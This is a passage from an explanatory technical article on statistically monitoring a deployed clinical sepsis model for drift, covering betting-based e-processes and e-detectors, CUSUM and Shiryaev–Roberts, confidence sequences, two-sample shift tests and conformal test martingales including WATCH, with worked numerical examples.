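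Because of the overshoot past 100, the true average is between 104 and 119 cases. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 75 cases. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same rule of thumb, which divides the log of the threshold by the growth per case. It also warns that evidence can stop growing when a model drifts in a way the bet was not designed to detect.

The sepsis bet fails if the error rate rises only to 12%. The average change in log wealth per case is then 0.12 × 0.693 − 0.88 × 0.118 = −0.020, so the gambler's wealth shrinks toward zero even though the hypothesis is false. This bet makes money only if the true rate is above about 14.5%. A gambler who correctly guessed 12% would bet more cautiously, multiplying wealth by 1.2 after an error and by 0.978 after a correct case. Log wealth would then grow by 0.0021 per case, and reaching a wealth of 100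 would take about 2,190 cases, or eleven weeks. No other bet grows faster at that error rate. Small changes are slow to detect with any test because each case provides little information about them.

Because the hospital tolerates a rise of two percentage points, the gambler bets against a rate of 12% instead of 10%, and the hospital no longer needs to spend eleven weeks detecting a rise to 12%. The fair multipliers for a guess of 20% become 1.67 and 0.91. Large changes take longer to detect with this tolerance, and a true rate of 20% now takes about 178 cases.

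In practice, nobody knows the new error rate in advance. One solution is to divide the starting wealth among several gamblers with different guesses and track the total. A sum of unprofitable games is still unprofitable, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. With four gamblers given equal shares, the total is always at least a quarter of what the best of them would have made with the full stake, so log wealth is lower by at most ln 4 = 1.39. The table shows roughly how many cases each approach needs to reach a wealth of 100.

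| True error rate | Bet that guesses 20% | Best bet for the true rate | Four gamblers (12%, 15%, 20%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | loses money | 2,190 | 2,850 |
| 15% | 1,194 | 376 | 490 |
| 20% | 104 | 104 | 135 |
| 30% | 37 | 30 | 39 |

Hedging needs up to 30% more cases than the best bet, but that is a small increase for protection against a bet that never makes money. The gamblers must share one stake. Giving each a full unit and following whichever is richest would mean picking the best bet in hindsight, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) warn in *E-detectors* generally breaks the guarantee.

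A second solution is to have one gambler who, before each case, sets the guess to the error rate seen so far, or to a cautious version of it. The guarantee still holds because the gambler bets before seeing the outcome, but the gambler needs the first cases to learn what to bet on.

### Confidence sequences

The hospital learns from an alarm that the error rate is above 10%, but not what the rate is. The same idea can be used to estimate it. Imagine one gambler for every possible error rate, each betting that this rate is wrong. At any time, the estimate is the set of rates not yet ruled out, meaning those whose gamblers have never reached 1/α. The gambler who bets against the true rate has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α, so with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the true rate at every moment.

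Such a series of sets is called a confidence sequence. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) credits the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. If the hospital publishes an ordinary 95% confidence interval every week, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and eventually one will miss it. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The hospital can therefore keep the overlap of all the intervals so far, so its estimate never gets less precise.

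The intervals have to be wider to earn this. Shekhar and Ramdas give a formula for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, in which the interval after t cases extends on either side of the average by

1.7 × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t].

For α = 5% and 1,000 cases, this is 0.130, compared with 0.062 for the ordinary interval, so the confidence sequence is about 2.1 times as wide. After a million cases the ratio is still only about 2.2. Checking without limit therefore requires a little over four times as much data for the same precision. That is a lot of extra data for a study with a fixed end date, where an ordinary interval would do, but in a monitor that runs for years, the confidence sequence stays valid under continuous checking, which the ordinary interval doesn't guarantee at any sample size.

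A confidence sequence can also serve as a test. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when the lower bound on current risk exceeds the upper bound on validation risk plus the tolerance. Using an upper bound on validation risk accounts for the uncertainty in the hospital's 10%, which is an estimate from 1,000 stays.

### Limiting false alarms for ever, or on average

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. People who monitor factories and power networks usually accept a weaker guarantee, a minimum average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The daily 1% test has an average run length of 100 days. A hospital can reasonably use that test if it expects three or four false alarms a year and has staff to investigate them, but people are misled if they read the 1% as the chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

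Suppose many hospitals run monitors on models that never change. If the guarantee is a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm, at least 99% of the monitors stay silent for good. If it is instead an average run length of one year, every monitor may eventually raise a false alarm. When run lengths are roughly exponential, as they are for many standard detectors, about 63% of the monitors would raise a false alarm within the first year.

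A rule can also have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at the first case half the time, and at case 2,000 otherwise, has an average run length of about 1,000 cases, but a hospital wouldn't want it. For this reason, Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, recommends a stronger guarantee. For a target of b cases, the average run length should be at least b, and the chance of a false alarm by case t should be at most t/b. If b is 10,400, which is a year of stays at 200 a week, the chance of a false alarm in the first week is at most 1.9%.

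Neither of these guarantees implies the other. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) describes a rule that is equally likely to raise its alarm at any of the first b cases. The rule meets the t/b limit at every case, but its average run length is only (b + 1)/2. A hospital buying a monitor should ask for both numbers.

### Why a quiet history slows detection

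The weaker guarantee has an advantage when a model starts failing late. The calculations so far have assumed that the model was already failing when the gambler began. Most models work well for a while first, and the gambler loses money during that time. At a true error rate of 10%, the sepsis bet lowers log wealth by an average of 0.037 per case. After 1,000 such cases, or five weeks, the gambler's initial 1 has typically shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁶. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the gambler has to win back this loss before making any progress towards 100. Reaching 100 then takes about 930 cases instead of 104. Each extra case before the jump adds about 0.83 of a case to the delay.

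The remedy is to let new gamblers join. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s, a new gambler arrives at every case with a fresh unit of wealth, and the score is the total that all of them hold. If Lₙ is the multiplier at case n (2 for an error and 8/9 for a correct case), the score starts at zero and follows

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is older still. Its score is the wealth of the most successful gambler so far:

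Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

CUSUM works like a single gambler whose wealth the hospital restores to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. With the sepsis bet, the CUSUM score can never drop below 8/9, so losses don't accumulate over a long quiet period and delay a later alarm.

These scores are no longer e-processes, because money keeps coming in. After n cases the gamblers have brought in n units, so if nothing has changed, the expected total is at most n. Shin and colleagues call any score with this property, at whatever moment someone stops, an e-detector. They use the property to prove that an e-detector controls false alarms. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches b, the expected score at that moment is at least b. The expected number of cases so far must be at least as large, so the average run length is at least b. Ramdas shows that the t/b limit also follows from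 the argument behind Ville's inequality, with t units of money in place of one.

A threshold of 100 previously gave a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but for an e-detector it guarantees only an average of 100 cases between false alarms, which is half a week. To get down to one false alarm a year, the hospital needs a threshold of 10,400, and the delay at an error rate of 20% is then about 208 cases. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay when the change is large. Making them ten times rarer adds about 52 cases at an error rate of 20%, but about 1,100 at 12%, with the best bet for that rate.

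A monitor can also restart and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the new gamblers then have to share a single unit instead of each bringing their own. In Farran's version, the gambler who joins at case s receives 1/(s(s + 1)), and these stakes add up to 1 over an endless stream. Late starters get very little, so they need longer to reach the threshold. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) compares the two designs, which differ only in these weights. The table gives approximate delays for the sepsis bet when the error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

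| Quiet cases before the change | One gambler from the start (1% ever) | Shared stake (1% ever) | New unit per case (average run length 10,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 119 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 930 | 415 | 208 |
| 10,000 | 8,370 | 519 | 208 |

The single gambler is best only if the model is failing from the first day. With a shared stake, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the failure begins. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that this growth is unavoidable. Any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must require stronger evidence as time passes, even if the distributions before and after the change are known from the start.

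In their experiments, restarting sped up detection when the shift came late. On simulated data, an earlier betting method, which learns its bets from the stream without restarting, had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 unshifted observations. In a test on photographs, the researchers showed an image classifier 8,000 clean images and then corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, their restarting method detected the corruption after 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. When the corruption came after only 125 clean images, the older methods were quicker because they were designed to place no bets during a warm-up period.

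A long period without change delays detection by reducing the gambler's wealth, and also by making the bets slower to adapt if they are learned from all past cases. In Farran's monitor, the bets follow a histogram of past data, and the longer the history before the change, the more new cases it takes to reshape the histogram.

All these bets assume that the hospital knows what normal is. If it doesn't, it can compare earlier cases with later ones. Shekhar and Ramdas calculate one confidence sequence forwards from the first case and another backwards from the latest. If the error rate has changed, the two settle on different values, and the alarm goes off when they no longer overlap. The average run length is at least 1/(2α). They also describe a simpler version that uses only the forward sequence and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. Its delay grows with the length of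 the period before the change, roughly as the square root once that period is long. Either version needs enough cases from before the change to learn the old rate, and a model that was already failing on its first day will look stable if its error rate doesn't change.

The choice between the two guarantees depends on what happens after an alarm. A shared stake suits an alarm that would take the model out of service for months, because a single false alarm would be very disruptive. If an alarm only sends an analyst to look at the data, after which the monitor restarts, an average run length of a year is better, because the detection delay stays short however long the model has worked well.

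### When a control chart is enough

Factories used control charts long before e-detectors existed, and for some purposes these charts are still enough. The simplest is the Shewhart chart, which plots a number for each period and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. If the sepsis model's error rate is 10%, a week of 200 stays has 20 errors on average, and the chart raises an alarm at 33 or more. Chance alone produces that many in about 0.3% of weeks, or one false alarm every six or seven years. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the chart has a 91% chance of catching the change in the first full week.

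The same chart is poor at detecting small changes because it uses only the current week's data. At an error rate of 12%, only about 4% of weeks cross the limit, so the average wait for an alarm is around half a year. CUSUM detects small changes sooner because it accumulates evidence from week to week. Shin and colleagues note that when the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length.

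A hospital that knows its baseline can also use a much lower CUSUM threshold than the general guarantee requires. A threshold of 10,400 is safe whatever the data look like, but if cases are independent and the error rate is known to be 10%, a threshold of a few hundred gives the same average run length. This cuts the delay in detecting a rise to 20% from about 208 cases to roughly 130. The hospital can find the right threshold by simulation or by replaying a long, stable stretch of its own log.

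A classical chart is enough when the baseline is known and steady, the cases are close to independent, and there is enough history to set the threshold. Many counts of missing values or failed data transfers meet these conditions. Error rates in a hospital often don't, because the patients change with the seasons and the usable history may be a single validation set. In *Who Drifted*, a calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept to its false-alarm rate, but it needed calibration data and missed a subtle real drift that the betting test usually found.

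Shin and colleagues illustrate the harder case with basketball. They tracked the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers game from 2010 to 2018 to detect when a losing team became a good one. These differences followed no convenient distribution, and the team's results varied too much from year to year to calibrate a threshold on old seasons. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000 so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, which is more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James rejoined the team. For data like these, they recommend Shiryaev–Roberts over CUSUM. Without a reliable way to lower the CUSUM threshold, both methods have to use the same one. The Shiryaev–Roberts score is the sum of all the gamblers' wealth, so it never reaches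 that threshold later than the CUSUM score does.

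## Checking whether new data still resemble the reference data

The hospital can settle a bet on the sepsis model's errors only after it learns which patients had sepsis, which can take more than a week. The patients' measurements and the model's score reach the log within a minute, so a monitor that uses only these can start straight away. But this monitor tests the no-change hypothesis, so its alarm means that the data have changed, not necessarily that the model has got worse.

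### Signals that need no outcome

A log entry holds several signals that are ready before the outcome. A test needs each of them as a number or a category.

| Signal | What the monitor tests | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feature, such as heart rate | The value itself, feature by feature | Older patients, a recalibrated instrument |
| Missing values | Present or missing, or a count per case | A broken laboratory feed, new ordering habits |
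| Embedding of an image or text | Distance to the most similar other case | A new scanner, a new kind of clinical note |
| Predicted score | The probability, or how unsure the model is | Input changes that the model reacts to |

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network produces to summarise an image or a text, so that similar inputs get similar lists. A monitor is model-agnostic if it takes its embeddings from a separate network, but not if it takes them from the inner layers of the monitored model. Because lists of numbers have no natural order, *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) reduces each embedding to its distance from the nearest other one. For a model that chooses among many classes, researchers often use the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class and highest when it spreads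 it evenly.

Every reduction discards information. If the hospital's patients get older but also arrive with milder symptoms, the two changes can cancel out in the model's score, although both are visible in the raw features. But changes in features the model doesn't use mostly leave the score unaffected, so monitoring the score avoids some pointless alarms.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from one distribution. For a single number, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value z, it compares the share of old cases at or below z with the share of new cases at or below z, and it uses the largest gap:

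D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

With 1,000 validation stays and 200 new ones, a gap of about 0.105 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose 30% of the validation patients were over 75 and 42% of the new ones are. The gap at age 75 is 0.12, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no change. But if the hospital tests 14 inputs and applies the Bonferroni correction, each test uses a level of 0.05/14, which raises the required gap to about 0.138, and the same change in age is no longer significant.

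Other tests compare many variables at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by measuring how similar pairs of cases are. If nothing has changed, an old patient and a new one are on average as similar as two old patients or two new ones. To get a p-value, the test pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

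The analyst can also compare old and new data by training a classifier on half of the cases to tell old from new and testing it on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new cases, the classifier should be right about half the time if nothing has changed. If it gets at least 59 of 100 test cases right, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on images, for which there was no settled practice at the time. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, for instance by adding noise, rotating the images or removing most examples of one class. The best method on average was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the model's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift.

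| New images | Model's output probabilities | Raw pixels | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

This helps with monitoring from outside, because the log already contains the output probabilities. Detection rates varied widely around the averages, though. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected faint noise in only 10% of trials. When the researchers removed images of one class, it detected the change in 7% of trials with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. A similar change could go undetected in the sepsis model's data, since a bad winter also changes how common each outcome is. The individual percentages are rough because each setting had only five random splits of the data.

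Ready-made software now offers most of these tests. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried three open-source libraries on aerial photographs. They trained models on one collection and ran them on another, where the smallest model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They then ran the tests on the shifted images in windows of 16, 32 or 64. Detection generally improved with window size, but it also depended on the test. A Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps instead of taking the largest gap as Kolmogorov–Smirnov does, detected the shift consistently with 16 images. A comparison based on Hellinger distance, from a different library, needed much larger windows. These detection rates cover only shifted windows, so they don't show which tests also raise alarms when nothing has changed.

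### One odd patient or a changed population

Hospital staff who want to know whether to trust one prediction need a detector that flags unusual single inputs. To find out whether the model's validation results still apply, they need a test on many cases. A 104-year-old patient is unusual, but admitting one every year or two is not a change in the patient population. If the average age of patients rises from 60 to 70, the population has changed, although hardly any of the new patients would look unusual alone.

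Almansour and Tonguz also tried six detectors for single images on the same shift. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold that catches 95% of shifted images, they would also have flagged 83% to 88% of ordinary ones, which makes them nearly useless for judging one image.

The same weak signal becomes strong when pooled over many images. An AUROC of 0.73 means that a shifted image looks stranger, on average, than 73% of ordinary images, compared with 50% for an ordinary image. In a window of 16 images, chance moves this average by about 7 percentage points, so a rise of 23 points is more than three standard errors. However, the window takes time to fill. The hospital, with 200 stays a week, would wait about 13 hours for 16 patients, whereas the single-image detectors needed between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image.

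Population tests are weak when only a few cases have changed. With 100 images, the best method in *Failing Loudly* detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit such cases better.

### The conformal test martingale, step by step

The two-sample tests above are designed for one look at the data. A conformal test martingale turns the comparison into a series of bets, so that the hospital can check it as often as it likes. (A martingale is the wealth of a gambler in an exactly fair game.) For each new patient, the monitor takes five steps:

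1. **Strangeness score.** It calculates a number that is higher for stranger cases, such as the distance from this patient's measurements to those of the most similar reference patient.
2. **Rank.** It counts how many of the n reference cases have a higher score.
3. **P-value.** It divides the count by n + 1, after adding a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for the new case itself and settles ties. If 49 of 1,000 reference patients are stranger than the new one, p is about 0.05.
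4. **Bet.** It multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5), which is 1.5 for the strangest possible patient and 0.5 for the most ordinary.
5. **Wealth.** It keeps the running product, which starts at 1, and raises an alarm at 100.

If three patients have p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, the multipliers are 1.45, 1.40 and 1.42, and the gambler's wealth is 2.88. The multiplier can't exceed 1.5, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86, so the wealth takes at least 12 cases to reach 100, however extreme they are. If the p-values after a change are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, it takes about 18 cases.

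The bet is fair because, if the cases are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Every p-value between 0 and 1 is then equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. If each case joins the reference set after its turn, the p-values are also independent of one another. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. This limit holds whatever the data look like and whichever strangeness score the hospital picks, though a bad score makes detection slow or impossible.

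This simple bet loses money while nothing is wrong, and after 100 ordinary patients the gambler typically has about 0.01 left. It also loses when new cases look suspiciously ordinary, even though that is a change too. Prinster and colleagues therefore split the wealth between a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones, and a reserve that isn't bet, and they keep moving some of it among the three.

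Bets on the average rank miss some changes. Suppose the hospital uses the predicted probability as the score, and the predictions become more extreme in both directions. The high and low ranks then cancel out in the average. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, simulated this by increasing the standard deviation of a stream from 1 to 1.5 without changing its average. Three methods that bet on the average rank almost never detected the change in 1,000 cases. A bet on how far each rank lies from the middle detected it in nearly every run. The hospital can divide its stake equally between the two kinds of bet, which leaves it with at least half the wealth it would have had from the better bet alone.

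The distribution of the p-values is known when there is no shift, so a computer can also simulate as many shift-free runs as needed. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses such runs to find a sharper alarm threshold for a monitor with a fixed end date.

### How new cases dilute the evidence

The standard method adds every new case to the reference set, which keeps the p-values independent. After a change, however, the first changed cases join the set too, so later changed cases start to look normal, a problem researchers call contamination.

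An extreme example shows how fast this happens. Suppose the hospital has 100 reference patients, and after a change every new patient is stranger than all of them. The first new patient gets a p-value of about 0.005. The hundredth is also compared with 99 earlier new patients who are just as strange, so the average p-value rises to 0.25. By the 900th it is 0.45, close to the average of 0.5 expected without a change. About twelve cases are enough to detect a change this large, but a subtle one needs many more, and the evidence may fade before the gambler's wealth reaches 100.

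Podkopaev and Ramdas tested martingales in simulations where the mix of outcomes changed. When a harmful shift was present from the first case, the martingales did not grow, because a stream that is shifted throughout is still exchangeable. When the shift came early in deployment and lowered accuracy by more than 10%, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of runs.

Freezing the reference set to avoid this problem breaks the guarantee. Suppose the 100 reference patients happened to be slightly sicker than usual. Ordinary new patients would then keep ranking as slightly healthier than expected, and a gambler who noticed could get rich even though nothing had changed. Two methods from 2026 fix this in different ways.

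### Conditional conformal martingales

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, freeze the reference set and charge the gambler a toll on every bet. The multiplier is

1 + C × [η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε],

where η is the direction and size of the bet, C is a constant that keeps the result positive, and ε is the toll. The toll covers the largest error that the reference set is likely to contain. In the simplest version, ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the real error is larger.

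With δ at 10% and 1,000 reference patients, the correction for the limited reference sample is 0.039, so evidence of a change builds up only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that. With 100 patients the correction is 0.122, and the monitor will miss many moderate changes. Shaer and colleagues tested the method on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and snow, using the entropy of a classifier's predictions as the score. It detected the corruption sooner than the standard martingale when it had about 500 or more reference images.

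The test guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hospital has drawn a reference set for which the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If α is 5% and δ is 10%, the overall chance of a false alarm could be as high as 14.5%. In simulations with bell-shaped data, it stayed below 5% because the test's correction is usually larger than necessary.

Kuang and Xia found cases where it did not. One has five reference values and a δ of 90%, which nobody would use. In the more important case, the data had only two equally common values, and the method raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. The method ranks each new value by the share of reference values at or below it. With two values, this share is about 0.5 or 1, so it averages 0.75 even though nothing has changed. A hospital that rounds its risk scores to the nearest 10% could have a milder form of this problem, and should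 break ties at random.

Liu and colleagues keep the toll but choose the bets differently. Their method splits the gambler's wealth among cash, a bet that scores will rise and a bet that they will fall. It reacted faster to late shifts and needs no settings apart from α and δ. But its total computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of cases, which can matter for a system that handles millions.

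### Predictive rank martingales

Kuang and Xia replace the toll with exact odds. The n reference scores cut the number line into n + 1 gaps, and each new score falls into one of them. At first all gaps are equally likely. Whenever a score lands in a gap, that gap is probably wider than it seemed, so its odds go up. If Nⱼ is the number of earlier new cases in gap j, the chance that case t lands there is

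(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t).

Three reference scores leave four gaps, and the first new score has a 1/4 chance of falling in each. If it falls in the top gap, the second new score has a 2/5 chance of falling there too. A gambler betting at these odds gains no advantage from an unusual reference set, because the odds already account for that possibility. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for a reference set of any size, without adding δ.

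The method did especially well with very small reference sets. Kuang and Xia tested it on small photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption and counted how many corrupted images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Reference images | Predictive rank martingale | Standard martingale | Conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
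| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

These sets have far fewer than the 500 images that the conditional method needs, so the comparison favors the new method. With 1,000 reference values and simulated data, the predictive rank martingale still came first in all nine settings, but it needed only 10% to 23% fewer cases than the conditional method.

Some dilution remains because the odds are updated using the new cases. If the stream has changed from the start, the expected signal from the t-th new case is (n + 1)/(n + t) times that from the first, where n is the size of the reference set. When the stream is as long as the reference set, a new case carries about half the signal of the first.

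Kuang and Xia also prove that, for every method with this kind of guarantee, waiting longer once monitoring has started can't make up for a small reference set. An endless stream can reveal the new distribution perfectly, but the hospital knows the old one only from its reference cases. Suppose a score with a bell-shaped distribution shifts by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference cases and a 5% false-alarm limit, no such method can have more than a 72% chance of ever detecting the shift. With 100 cases, the maximum is above 99.9%. If the score shifts by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, the maximum is about 47% even with 1,000 cases.

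### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts and diagnosing the rest

All the methods so far raise an alarm for any change that their score detects. WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, is designed not to raise an alarm when the patients have changed but the link between their measurements and outcomes has not. Its main martingale scores each case by how far the prediction was from the true outcome, so it can't score a case until the outcome is known. A second martingale uses only the inputs and can run immediately.

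The main martingale adapts by weighting each case in proportion to how much more common that kind of patient has become. The weights, including one for the new case, add up to 1. The p-value is the total weight of the cases with higher strangeness scores than the new case, plus a random share of the weight of any ties.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 reference patients were over 80, but half of the new patients are. Each older reference patient now counts 2.5 times (50% divided by 20%) and each younger one 0.625 times. The model makes a large error on a new patient of 85, and only 60 older and 20 younger reference patients had larger errors. The ordinary p-value is about 0.08. The weighted one is (60 × 2.5 + 20 × 0.625)/1,000, or about 0.16. This patient looks less unusual after weighting because the model was always less accurate for people over 80, and they now count for more.

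Nobody tells the system how the mix of patients has changed, so it has to estimate the weights. The process runs as follows:

1. Both martingales start with equal weights. The input-only one scores each patient by the distance to the nearest neighbour.
2. When the input-only martingale passes a set level, WATCH freezes the reference set of the main one.
3. It trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, turns the classifier's probabilities into weights, and updates them with each case.
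4. If the main martingale still reaches its threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Input-only martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | A mild covariate shift that the weights can absorb |
| Alarm | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Quiet | Alarm | A concept shift |

A shift is too extreme to correct by reweighting the reference data when those data contain no patients like the new ones, because there is nobody similar to give more weight.

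An earlier paper, *Testing for concept shift online* (2020), instead diagnoses the change with two martingales. One compares each case only with earlier cases that had the same label, and the other tracks only the labels. In a bad winter, the label martingale would grow because sepsis is more common, but the first would stay flat as long as patients with sepsis look the way they used to. According to Prinster and colleagues, such methods suit problems with few classes, while WATCH also works when the model predicts a quantity.

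### What WATCH achieved on real data

Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on data from a US survey of medical spending. After 500 ordinary cases, they created a shift by sampling certain kinds of people more often. The shift was harmless in that prediction intervals designed to contain 90% of the true values still did so. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. These results are averages over 200 random repeats.

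One experiment brightened small photographs in stages. The standard martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, when more than half of the images were still unaltered. WATCH reacted at the middle level but did not reach its alarm threshold until the strongest, when 30% were unaltered. These results are averages over only five runs.

The concept-shift experiments compared WATCH with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which track risk directly, by the mean number of cases before an alarm. One pair of columns shows results with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, and the other shows results with a required average run length of 20,000 cases.

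| Dataset | WATCH, 1% ever | Risk test, 1% ever | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Risk test, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times faster than the risk test under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, the difference was much smaller, and WATCH was not faster on the bike data. The risk test needs evidence that the loss has gone up, while WATCH can use any change in the pattern of errors as evidence. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH on all three datasets, so WATCH's adaptation slowed detection very little.

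The diagnosis is less certain than the table of causes suggests. If the input-only martingale raises no alarm, it may have missed a covariate shift, in which case WATCH would wrongly diagnose a concept shift. If an epidemic changes both the mix of patients and what their symptoms indicate, both martingales can raise an alarm, and the result looks like an extreme covariate shift. Badly estimated weights can have the same effect, because the hypothesis being tested includes the assumption that the weights are correct.

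The error rate can also change without the main martingale raising an alarm. If the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 50% and the model is worse for them, the average error rises, but the weights correct for this kind of change, so the martingale does not grow. The prediction intervals for these patients remain valid, but a hospital that acts on simple alerts gets more wrong ones and would need a separate check on risk.

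In a later version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues added a missing assumption. Earlier versions stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct, but a counterexample with three observations shows that this is false. The researchers found the gap by using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The added assumption, called bag sufficiency, is that the next case can depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Independent cases always meet this condition, so the correction does not affect the hypothesis in their experiments. A ward where each patient tends to resemble the previous one would violate it.

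### Many detected shifts do no harm

Critics of input monitoring object that data change all the time and that most changes don't matter, and there is good evidence for this. In *Failing Loudly*, the tests easily distinguished photographs of objects taken from opposite sides, yet the classifier was just as accurate on both. The tests even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the handwritten digits that researchers had used for two decades. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, also warn that tests which compare distributions without labels can raise false alarms on benign shifts. Across 14 datasets, their own detector was less prone to such alarms than existing detectors, but it requires retraining part of the model, which a hospital with a proprietary product can't do.

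The objection is right that a change in patients shouldn't automatically switch off the hospital's sepsis model, because the model would then rarely run. But an alarm on the inputs can still tell staff when to pay for labels and which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to separate old cases from new ones, picked the cases it was most confident were new, and compared the model's predictions with the true labels. This let them tell harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The hospital could likewise ask a doctor to review a few dozen charts this week. These patients differ most from the earlier ones, so their error rate probably overstates the harm to the average patient, but that bias is tolerable in an early check.

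Input tests also help staff find out why a model's errors have increased. If error rates rise on the same day that the share of missing lactate results jumps, staff can start by investigating the missing results. If the mix of patient ages changes only slightly, WATCH-style weights can prevent an alarm, provided that labels arrive.

### Days, nights and seasons

Hospital data are rarely exchangeable because they vary with the time of day and the season. Patients who arrive at night are often sicker than those who arrive by day, and infections are more common in winter than in summer. These patterns can cause a conformal martingale to signal a shift even when nothing is wrong with the model.

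Shaer and colleagues ran several tests on a simulated stream in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. The stream has no trend or break, but high values tend to follow high values, and low values tend to follow low ones. The conditional martingale detected this dependence fastest, followed by the standard martingale. Detection counts as a success in their experiment because the reference data were independent, but in a hospital it would in practice be a false alarm.

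Suppose the p-values average 0.4 at night and 0.6 by day, and so 0.5 over a full day. If a gambler learns this pattern and bets on small values at night and large ones by day, their wealth would reach 100 and trigger the alarm after roughly 60 to 80 patients, or two to three days at this hospital. This doesn't violate the 1% guarantee, which applies only when the hypothesis being tested is true, and here it was false from the start. Raising the threshold would only delay the alarm, because the gambler's wealth would keep growing.

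Rabanser and colleagues left correlation over time as an open problem in 2018, and there is still no general solution. The hospital has several partial ones, each with a cost:

- It can compare like with like, so that a night patient in January competes only with reference patients from winter nights. This needs at least a year of logs and leaves fewer reference cases for each comparison, which lowers the ceiling on what any test can detect.
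- It can take the rhythm out of the score by predicting each measurement from the hour and the month and testing what is left over. This works as far as the prediction is right.
- It can collect a week of patients and shuffle them before testing. Shuffling removes the order of day and night within the week but not the seasons, and it delays every alarm by up to a week.
- It can treat each week as a single case. Weeks within one season are much closer to exchangeable than hours, but the simple bet described above would then need at least 12 weeks to reach 100.

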